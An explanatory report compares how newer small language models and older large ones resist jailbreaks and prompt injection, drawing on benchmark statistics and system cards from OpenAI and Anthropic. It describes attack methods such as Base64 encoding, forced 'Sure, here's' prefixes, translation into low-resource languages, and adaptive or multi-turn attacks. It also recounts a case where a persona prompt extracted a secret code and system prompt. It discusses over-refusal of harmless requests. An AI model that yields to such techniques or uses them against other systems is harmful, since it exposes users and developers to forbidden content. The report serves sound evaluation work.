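# Newer small models versus older large models in jailbreak resistance

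## What is compared, and what a comparison can show

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the forbidden content anyway. Most developers sell a large, expensive model alongside one or more small, cheap ones, and they release new versions every few months to a year. Occasionally, a new small model resists jailbreaks at least as well as the same company's older large one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, may be an early example.

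Comparing a newer small model with an older large one looks like a natural experiment, in which events rather than the researcher vary the factor of interest. If the smaller model wins, the result is not enough to conclude that newer safety training makes models robust and that size hardly matters, mostly for arithmetic reasons. That arithmetic usually relies on the attack success rate, which has its own problems.

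### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, a jailbreak, Alice manipulates her prompt until a safety-trained model tells her how to build a bomb. In the second, Bob uses a shopping assistant in his browser, and Charlie, a dishonest seller, plants text in a product page that pushes the assistant towards Charlie's goods. This is now called prompt injection, because Bob's request was proper and Charlie reached the model only through the page. Testers measure jailbreaks and prompt injection separately.

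Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a jailbreak attack more formally, as a transformation of a base request that the model should refuse into another prompt. The attacker might add an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the whole request in Base64. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight methods, including translation into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, a science-fiction frame, and an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps refining the prompt based on the target's replies. A tester can run the science-fiction frame from a fixed list of prompts, which is usually an easier test to pass than an adaptive attack.

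Both kinds of attack work on a model that receives text from several parties and must decide whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) put much of the blame on models that give a developer's system prompt no more weight than a stranger's text. An instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by ranking the system message above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above the output of tools such as a web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule precisely in *IH-Challenge*. The model starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranks, keeping only the replies that satisfy each party's instructions. If an instruction would leave no replies, the model ignores that lower-ranked party's conflicting instruction. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. In a milder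 example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give answers away, and a student pleads for the answer. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that a model can be excellent at following single instructions and still get wrong which instruction prevails. A jailbreak fits this scheme when the user's prompt conflicts with a higher-ranked safety policy.

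### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks that succeed, and lower is better. There are two common ways to compute it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, where an attempt counts as confirmed if at least four of five judges rule the reply harmful. That is a rate per attempt. Many other studies allow up to K attempts on each request and count the request as lost if any one of them succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

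1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%. The chance rises only because the attacker tries more times, while the model stays equally resistant to each attempt.

The formula takes p as fixed, but p varies between real requests, which makes it harder to convert one rate into the other. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of attempts. The first always fails on one request in ten and never on the rest, so its rate within 20 attempts is still 10%. The second fails one time in ten on every request, so its rate within 20 attempts is 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, the rate for a single attempt mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate within 49 attempts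 rose because more requests went from almost no chance of a successful jailbreak to a slight one.

Researchers do mix the two up. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request, and the 31% from a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies produce at least one success 98% of the time. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Anyone who compares published figures for an old model and a new one needs to check for the same mismatch.

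The method used to judge whether a reply counts as a success can also affect the result more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues scored translation attacks on three small open models in several ways. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. When they reviewed 50 selected replies from one of the models, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

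A judge's errors distort a comparison more when its error rates differ between models, as they can. If α is the true success rate of attacks on a model, the expected measured rate is the judge's true-positive rate times α, plus its false-positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are both vulnerable half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of each system's replies. The measured rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each. They also cite a study in which the judges often misread one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models. A new generation of training may well change how a model words its refusals, which would change the judge's errors too.

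The choice of attacks matters about as much. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but six of the attacks scored 0% against it and one scored 94%. A tester could make GPT-5.1 look nearly perfect or nearly defenceless by choosing which of those attacks to run. Two models' ASRs are therefore comparable only if both models faced the same attacks.

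Even a well-measured ASR is hard to interpret without the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that answered every prompt with an apology would score zero but be useless. OpenAI describes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as the classic shortcut that models learn when training rewards safety. Useful tests for it are harmless requests that look forbidden. Guo and colleagues, for example, give a model a password, state that it is not confidential, and count a refusal to reveal it as a failure. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence tried on 33 models, considers safety and usefulness together for the same reason, and names Llama Guard, a separate filter model from Meta, as a defence that leads on safety but reduces usefulness. If a new small model's ASR drops by ten points while its over-refusal rate rises by ten, the model may be refusing more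 requests of every kind.

The error can also run the other way, when the "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, they judged that only one request in ten clearly violated the policy it was meant to test. A sensible answer to such a request counts as a successful attack, so a newer model that refuses fewer harmless requests would look less robust than its predecessor.

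### Parameters, active parameters and size tiers

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, so a 70B model has 70 billion parameters. A dense model uses every weight to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its weights into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has two sizes: its total parameters and the active parameters used for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both for two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times the size of the smaller by total parameters, but 1.4 times by active parameters.

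It is unclear whether total or active parameters matter more for how well a mixture-of-experts model refuses harmful requests. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models on the same harmful requests, wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, complied with 41.0% of them, compared with 17.4% for the dense Llama-3.1-70B and 51.2% for the dense Qwen2.5-7B. Mixtral's rate is poor for a 47B model but about what one would expect from a 13B model. However, Mixtral was also the oldest model tested, and Pal thinks its age is just as likely to be the cause. Total parameters seem to be the better predictor of stored knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that they accounted for 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores on factual questions, while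 active parameters accounted for 41%. It is unknown whether this also applies to refusing requests.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the parameter counts of their main models secret, and outside estimates are rough. Li's method asks a model about 1,300 increasingly obscure factual questions and estimates its size from a curve fitted to 93 open models. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. The method gives no credit for a refusal, just as for a wrong answer, so models that refuse more get lower size estimates. This makes the estimates a poor control for size in a study of refusals. Li estimates about 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

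Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead has models supply the next word in sentences from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so the results give a lower bound on size. The bound can be far below the true size. For one open model with a trillion parameters, it was 111 billion. The two methods also give opposite trends for Anthropic's small models. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's figure, by Nikolić's account, falls by more than half.

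So people who compare commercial models use the size tier instead, which is the developer's own ranking by size and price. Names such as mini, Haiku or Flash mark the lower tiers. Within one generation, the tier is a decent substitute for actual size. Nikolić's size bounds for Anthropic's models matched the price order, with Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, although that order was not an input to the method.

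A tier can keep its name across generations while the model behind it grows. The bound for Google's Gemini Flash rose from 104 billion in version 2.5 to 405 billion in version 3, and the bound for the cheaper Flash-Lite rose from 27 billion in version 2.5 to 124 billion in version 3.1. Nikolić thinks these increases reflect either many more parameters or a basic change of architecture. By contrast, the bound for OpenAI's mini tier is 12 billion for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. If a tier has grown, a new Flash that beats an old Pro may not be the smaller model, and some of the improvement that seems to come from better training may come from size.

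### The two-by-two grid

This example uses invented figures and assumes that the models' sizes are known. It arranges four models from one developer in a grid, two sizes by two generations. R is robustness, the percentage of attacks that a model resists (100 minus its ASR). Every cell has to use the same attacks, number of attempts and judge.

| | Old generation | New generation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 80% |
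| Large model | 70% | 95% |

The comparison that attracts attention runs along the diagonal, from the large old model to the small new one. Add and subtract R(small, old), and the difference splits in two:

R(small, new) − R(large, old) = [R(small, new) − R(small, old)] − [R(large, old) − R(small, old)]

The first bracket is the generation gain, which is how much small models improved from the old training to the new. The second is the size gain, which is the large model's advantage over the small one in the old generation. With the invented figures, 80 − 70 = (80 − 50) − (70 − 50), or 10 = 30 − 20. The new small model scores ten points higher than the old large one because the generation gain is larger than the size gain.

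When a newer small model resists jailbreaks better than an older large one, the result shows only that the gain from the newer generation outweighed the loss from the smaller size, for the particular changes this developer made. It does not show that size has no effect. If the older model had been much larger, the same generational gain might not have been enough.

If a newer small model resists jailbreaks better than an older large one, that doesn't prove that training improved. If larger models are easier to jailbreak, the newer model can win because it is smaller, even if its generation brought no improvement. This is plausible, since the earlier studies that Pal reviews found robustness rising with size, falling with it, or unrelated to it, depending on the models and the attacks.

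Without the small old model, the diagonal difference can't be split into the effects of generation and size. The large new model provides a second estimate of each effect. In the grid, the generation gain is 30 points among small models and 25 among large ones, and the size gain is 20 points in the old generation and 15 in the new. If the two generation gains were equal, the effects of generation and size would simply add up. When they differ, as here, the value of the new training depends on the size of the model that gets it. The large new model also shows directly whether size still helps in the new generation. Here it does, because the large new model scores 95 and the small new model scores 80, a difference that the diagonal comparison alone would not show.

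These finer readings are less precise. Pal's rates rest on 400 prompts per model, which gives a margin of up to five points either way for a rate near 50%. The margin is about seven points for the difference between two such rates, and about ten for a difference between two differences, if the errors are independent. The gap between 30 and 25 in the grid would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Running identical prompts through all four models and comparing the results prompt by prompt can shrink the margin, but few published tables give enough detail for an outsider to make that comparison.

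Comparing models from a single developer is cleaner than comparing across developers because it removes a fair number of other differences, though not all. Two companies may disagree about what a model should refuse, so an answer that violates one company's rules may be acceptable to the other. They also use different data and run their models differently. Pal's study has several such differences. The small models ran locally in compressed form while the large ones ran on hosted services, and the sampling settings varied. The larger models also tended to be newer or better aligned, and even the Llama family combined small models of version 3.2 with a large one of version 3.1.

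The term "generation" is still vague because it refers only to a period of time. Between two releases, a developer may change the safety recipe (the part of training aimed at refusals and attacks), as well as the pretraining data, the architecture, the general fine-tuning and the filters around the model. The first bracket measures the combined effect of all these changes. Crediting the gain to the safety recipe requires ruling out other explanations, including that the small model learned its refusals from a larger new one.

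### Points and log-odds

The choice of scale also affects which model size appears to have improved more in the grid. Between generations, resistance rose by 30 percentage points for the small models and 25 for the large ones. But the large model's failure rate fell by a factor of six, from 30% to 5%, while the small model's fell by a factor of 2.5, from 50% to 20%. Log-odds reflect this difference. The odds of resisting an attack are R/(1 − R), with R as a fraction, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

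| Change | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, old to new (50% to 80%) | 30 | 1.39 |
| Large model, old to new (70% to 95%) | 25 | 2.10 |
| Small to large, old generation (50% to 70%) | 20 | 0.85 |
| Small to large, new generation (80% to 95%) | 15 | 1.56 |

On the log-odds scale, the large models gained more from the new generation. The advantage of size shrank from 20 to 15 points between generations, but it nearly doubled in log-odds. Both descriptions are correct, so someone who reports only one scale can support either conclusion. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the newer small model or the older large model leads, because log-odds rise whenever R rises.

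The effect is large in real data. Pal measured how much the jailbreak templates raised each model's ASR over the same requests asked plainly. The rise ranged from 7.6 to 59.0 points, which makes some models look several times as sensitive to the templates as others, but only from 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds. Much of the apparent difference came from the models' different ASRs on the plain requests. The ASR of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini rose by 20.6 points and that of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by 10.8, but Qwen's rise in log-odds was slightly larger (2.06 against 1.91), a difference well within the error.

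Log-odds also have a weakness: near the ends of the scale, a few misjudged replies can change them a lot. Pal's best models complied with only 1.8% of the plain requests, so a judge with a false-positive rate of about that size would account for all of those successes. The true rate would then be zero, and its log-odds undefined. Percentage points are steadier there, and they measure what a deployer presumably cares about, the number of harmful replies per hundred attacks. For a gain from 98% to 99.5% resisted, it seems wisest to report the change in both percentage points and log-odds, along with the raw counts.

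## OpenAI's small models against its older large ones

### GPT-4o mini

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, two months after GPT-4o. The software developer Willison (2024) calculated in *GPT-4o mini* that the new model cost 33 times less than GPT-4o per input token and 25 times less per output token. It was also the first model OpenAI released with instruction-hierarchy training, which the company said would help the model resist jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt. GPT-4o lacked this safety feature for some months. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI published no benchmark of the training's effect at launch.

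The first figure came from the researcher Edoardo Debenedetti, who ran GPT-4o mini through AgentDojo. This benchmark gives a model office-style tasks, plants hostile instructions in the material it reads, and counts how often the model carries them out. The Decoder reported that the smaller model's defence was 20 percent better than GPT-4o's. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, described the same result as a 20 percent lower attack success rate. Neither specified whether this meant percentage points or a relative change. If the attacks had worked on GPT-4o half the time, a drop of 20 points would leave 30 percent and a relative drop of 20 percent would leave 40 percent. The smaller model resisted prompt injection better on either reading, but this is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The Decoder added that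 Anthropic's Claude Opus did about as well or better, so a model could get such a score without OpenAI's new training.

Rehberger's tests were less encouraging. He set up an assistant called Bouncer, put a secret code in its system prompt, and told it never to reveal either. One user message got GPT-4o mini to adopt a pirate's identity and give up the code, and another got it to print the whole system prompt. He noticed that an attack's effect faded sooner in later turns, but resending the message restored it. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, a short comment on Rehberger's post, Willison concluded that the protection had "little impact at all" on common approaches to prompt injection. That goes further than the evidence, because a few successful attacks don't show how often attacks will succeed. Rehberger also tested a different conflict from Debenedetti. Rehberger's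 attacks came from the user and tried to override the system prompt, while Debenedetti's arrived in tool output, at the bottom of the hierarchy.

GPT-4o soon got the same kind of training. OpenAI tests this with the maths tutor described earlier, which is told not to give answers away. In the system card for o1 (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o resisted 33% of students' tricks when the instruction was in the system message. Less than two months later, in the card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported 62% for GPT-4o and explained that it had trained the model on the instruction hierarchy in the meantime. GPT-4o's scores rose on six of the nine hierarchy tests and fell on two. If its size stayed the same, as its name suggests, most of the rise probably came from training. This also means that the "older" large model in OpenAI's later tables had some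 newer safety training, which makes it harder for a small model to beat.

### o1-mini and o3-mini against GPT-4o

OpenAI's next small models, o1-mini and o3-mini, belong to its o-series of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trained the series to reason through its safety policies in that chain of thought, a method it calls deliberative alignment. GPT-4o answers straight away, so any gain in jailbreak resistance between these generations reflects both the new safety training and the addition of a chain of thought.

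A small OpenAI model's biggest lead over an older large one is on StrongReject, an academic set of known jailbreaks. For each request, OpenAI measured how safely the model behaved against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best. In January 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.37, o1-mini 0.72 and o3-mini 0.73. Because the scores cover only the most effective attacks, GPT-4o's 0.37 does not mean that 63% of all jailbreaks succeeded. The 36-point lead of o3-mini over GPT-4o (1.53 in log-odds) is much too large to be noise.

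OpenAI ran three other sets of jailbreaks on the same models, but none could have shown such a gap because GPT-4o already resisted nearly all of them. One set came from real ChatGPT traffic, one applied public jailbreaks to OpenAI's standard forbidden requests, and one came from human testers. All three models scored at least 0.95 on every set. On the human-written set, o1-mini scored slightly below GPT-4o, at 0.95 against 0.97. Similar scores this close to the maximum are weak evidence about which model is more robust.

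The small models resisted jailbreaks better without refusing everything. o3-mini complied with 92% of OpenAI's harmless requests about sensitive topics, and GPT-4o with 90%. Both complied with 88% of a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" eWeek later reported that o3-mini scored 0.80 for answering harmless requests, the highest of all the models on OpenAI's public results page, where the rest scored 0.65 to 0.79. The small models also did better on harmful requests without a jailbreak. In OpenAI's harder refusal test, o1-mini replied safely to 93% of requests, o3-mini to 90% and GPT-4o to 80%.

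A live test produced very different results from StrongReject. OpenAI put a near-final version of o3-mini in an online arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, where users tried to jailbreak it. An attack counted as successful if the reply triggered OpenAI's moderation filter and a second classifier found harmful content or complete, usable steps. The average ASR was 3.6% for o3-mini, 3.7% for o1-mini, 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1, the large reasoning model. The grid below shows the share of attacks each model resisted in the arena, alongside its StrongReject scores as percentages.

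| | GPT-4o generation | First reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | GPT-4o mini: no figures | o3-mini: StrongReject 73%, arena 96.4% |
| Large model | GPT-4o: StrongReject 37%, arena 96.0% | o1: StrongReject no comparable figure, arena 98.1% |

GPT-4o mini's cell is empty. OpenAI included the model in its tests of factual errors and bias in these cards, but not in its jailbreak tables. Without it, the diagonal difference can't be split as it was in the invented example. With the large new model, it can be split another way:

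R(small, new) − R(large, old) = [R(large, new) − R(large, old)] − [R(large, new) − R(small, new)]

The first bracket is the generation gain among large models, and the second is the size gain within the new generation. In the arena, these were 2.1 and 1.7 points, so the new small model's ASR was 0.4 points lower than the older large model's. The new generation roughly halved the large model's ASR, but moving down to the small model lost most of that improvement. OpenAI did not report the number of attempts and called the rates for o3-mini, o1-mini and GPT-4o comparable, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be noise.

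The lead shrank from 36 points to 0.4, and in log-odds from 1.53 to 0.11, so the scale doesn't explain the drop. The likelier reason is that the tests measured different things. StrongReject uses published attacks, which a developer can train against, and OpenAI scored only the most effective of them. The arena's users could invent their own attacks, and its average includes the weak ones. A newer model may be much better at resisting well-known jailbreaks but hardly better at resisting new ones.

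In a third comparison, size made no difference. Red teamers, people hired to attack a model, sent prompts to GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini without knowing which was which, and raters picked the safer replies. They preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o 73% to 83% of the time, depending on who did the rating, and split almost evenly between o3-mini and o1. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one model gave a reply that seemed unsafe. o3-mini refused 56% of the prompts and GPT-4o refused 34%. OpenAI noted that some of the prompts did not deserve a refusal, so raters may have preferred o3-mini partly for its caution.

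The result also depends on which model counts as the older large one. OpenAI released o1 eight weeks before o3-mini, and o1 had the lower ASR in the arena, at 1.9% against 3.6% for o3-mini. With o1-mini as the older small model, the original formula gives −1.7 = 0.1 − 1.8. The small models improved by only 0.1 percentage points in the arena between o1-mini and o3-mini, which offset little of the 1.8-point advantage of size.

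o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 10 to 27 points on all six instruction hierarchy tests in which someone tries to trick the model, such as the maths tutor and password protection tests. On the three tests in which two parties give conflicting instructions, o3-mini tied GPT-4o once and trailed it by three and five points on the other two. Resisting a trick and working out which instruction prevails seem to be partly separate skills, and only the first improved from GPT-4o to o3-mini.

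### o4-mini against o1

By April 2025, StrongReject was nearly saturated. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini replied safely to 96% of StrongReject prompts, compared with 97% for both o3 and the older o1. On jailbreaks written by human testers, o4-mini scored 99% and o1 scored 97%. These tests showed no clear difference between the small new model and the large older one.

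The instruction hierarchy tests could still distinguish between the models, and o4-mini did worse than o1 on eight of the nine. The gap was largest on the maths tutor test that put the tutor's instructions in the system message.

| | o1 generation | o3 generation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | o1-mini: no figures | o4-mini: StrongReject 96%, tutor 69% |
| Large model | o1: StrongReject 97%, tutor 100% | o3: StrongReject 97%, tutor 91% |

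The hierarchy tests again lack a result for an older small model, partly because o1-mini did not accept developer messages, which several of the tests need. On the tutor test, o4-mini scored 69%, down from 100% for o1. The newer large model accounts for nine points of that drop, and o4-mini scored another 22 points below it. OpenAI called o4-mini "slightly worse" on the hierarchy as a whole and added that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions, but the drop on the tutor test is more than slight. o4-mini also complied with fewer harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test, 81% against 86% for o1.

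The small tier's StrongReject scores of 73% in the January card and 96% in the April card don't establish that it improved by that much. OpenAI labelled the April score as a plain share of safe outputs and did not mention selecting the most effective attacks, as it had in January. Scores for the same model also changed between the cards, with o1 going from 70% to 89% on one test of keeping a forbidden phrase from a developer. OpenAI warns that it runs older models in their latest versions, so only comparisons within a single card are reasonably safe.

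GPT-4.1 mini would be a cleaner match for GPT-4o than any o-series model, because neither GPT-4.1 mini nor GPT-4o reasons before answering. OpenAI's April system card compares only o3, o4-mini and o1, so it doesn't cover this pair either. *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the OpenAI results page that eWeek covered, lists StrongReject and human-written jailbreaks among its tests, but OpenAI warns there that older tests stop showing meaningful differences as models improve.

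### GPT-5 mini

GPT-5 mini is evidence that small models can learn the hierarchy well, despite o4-mini's result. In a baseline OpenAI published in 2026 for an experiment with further training, GPT-5 mini held out on 96% of the tutor tests with orders in the system message and 97% with orders from the developer. On the three tests of plain conflict, it scored 83% to 86%, compared with 68% to 75% for o4-mini. On each of the five tests, it either beat o1's April score or came within four points of it. The tests have the same names in both documents, but OpenAI may have changed their contents, so the closeness to o1 is less certain than the large improvement over o4-mini. The improvement is unlikely to come from an increase in the size of OpenAI's mini models, since Nikolić's lower bound on their size was the same for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini.

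*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested one type of jailbreak on ten OpenAI models. The jailbreak failed in all 175 attempts on GPT-5 mini but succeeded in 14.3% of attempts on GPT-4o and 14.9% on GPT-4.1. It also succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on GPT-5.4, which is newer and larger than GPT-5 mini, but there were too few attempts to distinguish that rate from GPT-5 mini's zero.

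### GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-5.4

In March 2026, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a harder test that uses adaptive attacks over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results on this test for the full-size GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There is no figure for GPT-5.4 mini, so the comparison again lacks a small model.

GPT-5.6 came in three tiers that July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as half the price of the earlier GPT-5.5, and Luna as the cheapest. The clearest results by tier are for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests this by hiding instructions in search results and in the output of functions that the model calls. The grid gives the share of attacks resisted.

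| | GPT-5.4 generation | GPT-5.6 generation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | GPT-5.4 mini: no figure | Luna: 89.7% |
| Large model | GPT-5.4: 69.7% | Sol: 91.0% |

Luna, the cheapest of the new models, scored 20.0 points higher than the older flagship. The new flagship scored 21.3 points higher, so Luna showed almost all of the large models' gain between generations. Terra, the middle tier, did better than both new models at 94.6%, so robustness didn't follow the order of size. On an easier test of injections through connected services such as email, GPT-5.4 already scored 99.8%, too high for newer models to show much improvement.

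It is unclear how much of the 20-point difference would carry over to new attacks. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.4 card that its two injection tests came from the same data as its training and did not measure how well a model handles new attacks. The GPT-5.6 versions of these tests use stronger attacks in largely the same format. If OpenAI again trained on similar examples, Luna's score shows that a small model can learn to resist familiar attacks about as well as a large one.

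Luna was far ahead of GPT-5.4 on prompt injection, but there was no similar gain on jailbreaks. On the multi-turn test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so even the top of the range showed little sign of improvement between generations. OpenAI described these results as directional because the test was still changing. On difficult requests drawn from real conversations, Luna gave safe replies less often than GPT-5.4 in five of eight categories. Most of those gaps were about three points, but on gore, which OpenAI's policy defines narrowly, Luna scored 58.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.1%.

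### GPT-6 Luna against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI then changed its robustness training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) attributes a large improvement in the flagship's robustness to new techniques, including training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On a set of jailbreaks about hacking, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

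Figures like these can overstate a new model's advantage over older ones. OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak set in the Astra card by having attacker models look for prompts that worked on earlier GPT models, and it said the earlier models' low scores were expected. An old model will do badly on prompts chosen because they broke models like it, even if a new model is equally weak against a different set. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which checks whether Astra had merely learned one attacker's style but doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

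The multi-turn test is fairer in this respect, since its attackers adapt to whichever model they face and OpenAI didn't use them in training. The clearest recent jailbreak win for a small model also comes from this test. In October, OpenAI published results for two cheaper models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on those results, both models resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol at every limit on the number of attempts.

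Luna is the stronger of the two examples because OpenAI gives it to free users. GPT-6 Sol belongs to a lower tier than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the flagship, because Astra is now at the top. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. Comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore also sets a newer, cheaper model against an older flagship, despite their shared name.

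GPT-6 Luna's advantage did not extend to prompt injection. 鲍 reported that Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13%. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported a rise from 96.23%, apparently the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. If OpenAI ran the same test in both months, Luna was 0.43 points behind the older flagship. About 4.2% of injections got through to Luna and 0.21% to Astra, a twentyfold difference within one generation, although their resistance rates were only 3.99 points apart.

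## Anthropic's small models against its older large ones

Anthropic's main model tiers, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic has published scores for the older small model more often than OpenAI, whose tables usually omit them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) covers the previous small model, Haiku 3.5, and two older large ones, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. It also covers Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released weeks before Haiku 4.5.

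### Haiku 4.5 on harmful requests

Anthropic sent each model single requests that violate its usage policy, with no jailbreak around them, and single harmless requests on sensitive topics.

| | Harmless replies to forbidden requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 (small, old) | 99.72% (±0.20) | 4.26% (±0.75) |
| Opus 4.1 (large, old) | 98.76% (±0.29) | 0.08% (±0.09) |
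| Haiku 4.5 (small, new) | 99.38% (±0.21) | 0.02% (±0.04) |
| Sonnet 4.5 (large, new) | 99.29% (±0.22) | 0.02% (±0.04) |

Haiku 4.5 gave harmful replies half as often as Opus 4.1, 0.62% of the time against 1.24%. The 0.62-point gap is larger than the combined margin of about 0.36 points. But the grid formula splits the gap into a generation gain of −0.34 and a size gain of −0.96. The small models did not improve between generations on this test, and Haiku 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 only because Haiku 3.5 was already further ahead of Opus 4.1.

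Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the two Haiku models in the default mode, where a model answers without extended reasoning. This is the only mode Haiku 3.5 has. The gap was 0.32 points, with a combined margin of error of about 0.35.

Haiku 3.5 scored high, but it also refused about one harmless request in 23, including a question about the warning signs of radicalization that parents should look for. Haiku 4.5 answered nearly all such questions and still gave few harmful replies. The new generation improved mainly at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the first column alone doesn't show. It did slightly worse on scientific topics. When Anthropic asked how to synthesize the smallpox virus, Haiku 3.5 refused, while Haiku 4.5 gave long warnings and then a theoretical outline, which Anthropic considered nowhere near detailed enough to use.

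The card's closest test to a jailbreak uses conversations of up to 15 turns, in which an automated user works towards something forbidden, such as a biological weapon or a romance scam. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the time or less in all of them, although the two models were about equally safe on single requests. In one scenario, the user claims to be a molecular biologist and then drifts away from that work. Haiku 3.5 more often kept treating the user as a biologist, while Haiku 4.5 more often responded to the drift. Anthropic described Haiku 4.5's results as largely in line with Sonnet 4.5's but gave no figures for Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so it is unknown whether the new small model beat the older large ones on this test.

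Another test suggests that some of the improvement came from Haiku 4.5 following a developer's safety instructions far better, which is close to what instruction-hierarchy training aims for. Anthropic gave the models 49 malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, such as requests to write malware. With no extra instructions, Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4% and Haiku 3.5 refused 70.0%. After Anthropic added safety instructions to the system prompt and to the tool that reads files, Haiku 4.5 refused 99.2% and Haiku 3.5 refused 79.9%. The instructions also cut the share of permitted security tasks that Haiku 3.5 helped with from 82.0% to 66.6%, while Haiku 4.5's share fell by only about one point.

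### Haiku 4.5 on prompt injection

Anthropic's tool-use test hides instructions in files, scripts and the output of commands that the model runs. An attack succeeds if the model abandons its task to follow the hidden instructions. The grid shows the share of attacks each model resisted without the separate classifiers that Anthropic can run alongside it.

| | Older models | Haiku 4.5 generation |
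|---|---|---|
| Small model | Haiku 3.5: 91.6% | Haiku 4.5: 93.4% |
| Large model | Sonnet 4: 90.6% | Sonnet 4.5: 96.0% |

Haiku 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by 2.8 points. The generation gain among small models was 1.8 points and the size gain was −1.0, so the formula gives 1.8 − (−1.0) = 2.8. More than a third of the lead came from Sonnet 4 being weaker than the older small model.

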